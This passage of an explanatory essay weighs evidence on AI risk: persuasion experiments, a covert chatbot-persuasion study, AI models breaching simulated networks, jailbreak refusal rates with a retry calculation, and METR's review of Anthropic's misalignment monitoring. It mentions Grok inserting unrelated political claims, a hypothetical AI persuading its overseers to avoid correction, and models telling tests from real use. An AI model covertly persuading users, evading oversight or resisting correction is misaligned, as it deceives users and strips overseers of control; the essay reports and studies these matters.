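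People who fear that small harms will accumulate would look at how fast losses are growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts for 2031 imply that losses reported to the FBI will grow by about 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. Both rates are lower than the 26% growth in 2025. The figures provide almost no evidence about loss of control, because in every one of these cases a person was using the AI to steal.

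### The case that fears of misinformation were overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about misinformation after ChatGPT appeared were overblown. Many observers expected falsehoods to become more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. According to the paper, falsehoods were already plentiful, and their producers lacked readers. Better quality might not help either, because a polished fake can look less authentic than a crude one. Tailoring a message requires a way to target people, which a language model does not supply, and most recipients ignore targeted messages.

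Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. This supports the view that a new ability takes time to change society. It is weaker evidence about later elections, because the models of 2024 were much less capable than later ones.

Simon, Altay and Mercier had also said that nobody had shown AI content to be more persuasive, but researchers have since shown it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 different models. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Simon now accepts that AI can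 persuade, but argues that getting people's attention is harder.

The experiment also supports part of the 2023 argument. Models that included more facts in their answers persuaded more people, while tailoring the answers to each person made little difference.

### AI against champion debaters

The most demanding test so far compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

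| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

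Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

False claims were associated with changed opinions about as strongly as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A campaign trying to mislead voters would therefore gain from a model that makes many claims quickly, true or not.

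In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sums were very small, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that bigger decisions may be harder to influence.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

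### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation. In ordinary use, a company that wanted to influence people secretly would have to slip its views into conversations about something else. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball, which people soon noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler version of this tactic.

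Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally. Other people used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

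| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support, if people had voted on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error for that change (95%) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point difference for hidden argument could be due to chance, because its margin of error includes zero. The five-point scale, which combines three questions and is more sensitive, shows a tiny effect that is barely distinguishable from zero.

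These results do not conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because a chatbot can change someone's mind only if the person encounters its argument and then accepts it. Experiments with arranged conversations ensure that everyone encounters the argument. In the eight-week experiment, however, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

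The hidden argument also had less effect on the people who heard it. Assignment to the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate that hearing it moved those people by about 0.09 points on the five-point scale, roughly a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall effect of about 0.05 points, a tenth of the open conversation's 0.49. A typical hidden attempt had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

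More forceful hidden persuasion might work better, but people would be more likely to notice it. Even with this restrained version, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, and could keep trying for years instead of eight weeks.

### Who has reason to worry about persuasive AI

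The gap between the laboratory and ordinary life fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and we cannot. However, a successful covert campaign would be hard to see. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's lead carries over to the real world, but thinks people understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

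Cost limits AI persuasion as well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, a useful but moderate saving for a campaign.

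These experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but the size of AI's lead over professionals makes that prediction seem less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

People who fear gradual harm can reply that even a 1-point change could decide a close election, and that chatbots will have more opportunities to persuade people as they consult them about more of their lives. Researchers concerned about corporate power have reason to worry that the owners of persuasive models could decide which causes the models promote.

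A researcher who fears loss of control would be less reassured by the eight-week experiment. A system trying to avoid correction might need to convince only the few people who check its work, rather than an electorate, and those people already have long conversations with it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, but their experiments with strangers do not test it. However, trained staff who know they are dealing with an AI might be harder to persuade.

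### From a weak network to a hardened one

Hacking has changed fastest. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The government institute then built harder simulations with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulation, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

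GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had expected the simulation to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

This result is only a limited guide to what would happen at a real company, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start.

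The safeguards would hinder an attacker using the public version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Safeguards also work only while attackers cannot get an equally capable model without them.

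The simulation's lack of defenders may matter more. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found it little better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. A company with a good security team may therefore be much safer than the simulation suggests, but schools and small hospitals often have no such team.

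The result best supports the argument that AI is progressing too fast for institutions to keep up. Within eight months, models went from defeating a small, weak network to defeating one that the government's testers had expected to withstand them. Attackers can also use a new ability immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a test measures what a model can do, not how much harm people suffer. After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. That is close to the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, but it works only if organisations act before attackers do. The FBI's latest loss figures are for 2025, before any of these models existed, so they cannot show whether organisations are staying ahead of attackers.

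### Why the present risk of losing control looks low

Breaking into networks is also one of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. There are no yearly totals of such escapes, so the best evidence comes from people who examine the models and the companies' precautions.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that misalignment in its own models would cause a catastrophe, and judged it to be low as of July. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

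METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both sides can find support in this review. People who see AI as a normal technology can point out that independent experts looked for a serious danger and agreed that it was low. But METR's confidence does not rest mainly on the monitoring and restricted access that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Worried researchers can reply that a limit on ability protects only temporarily, because companies are working to remove it. The hacking results show how quickly one such limit can disappear, although they concern OpenAI's models and METR reviewed Anthropic's.

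Bengio and colleagues had reached a similar judgement about ability in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make one possible. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They describe the result as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lead to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

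Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues describe as doubting that people will lose control think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities. The progress of 2026 makes that position harder to defend, though breaking into an undefended network is much easier than holding out against everyone who would try to stop a rogue system. METR's review is a more direct challenge to experts who rely on monitoring, because METR found weaknesses in the monitoring at a company that takes this danger seriously. The review does not show that better monitoring would fail, and companies have some time to build it because the present risk is low.
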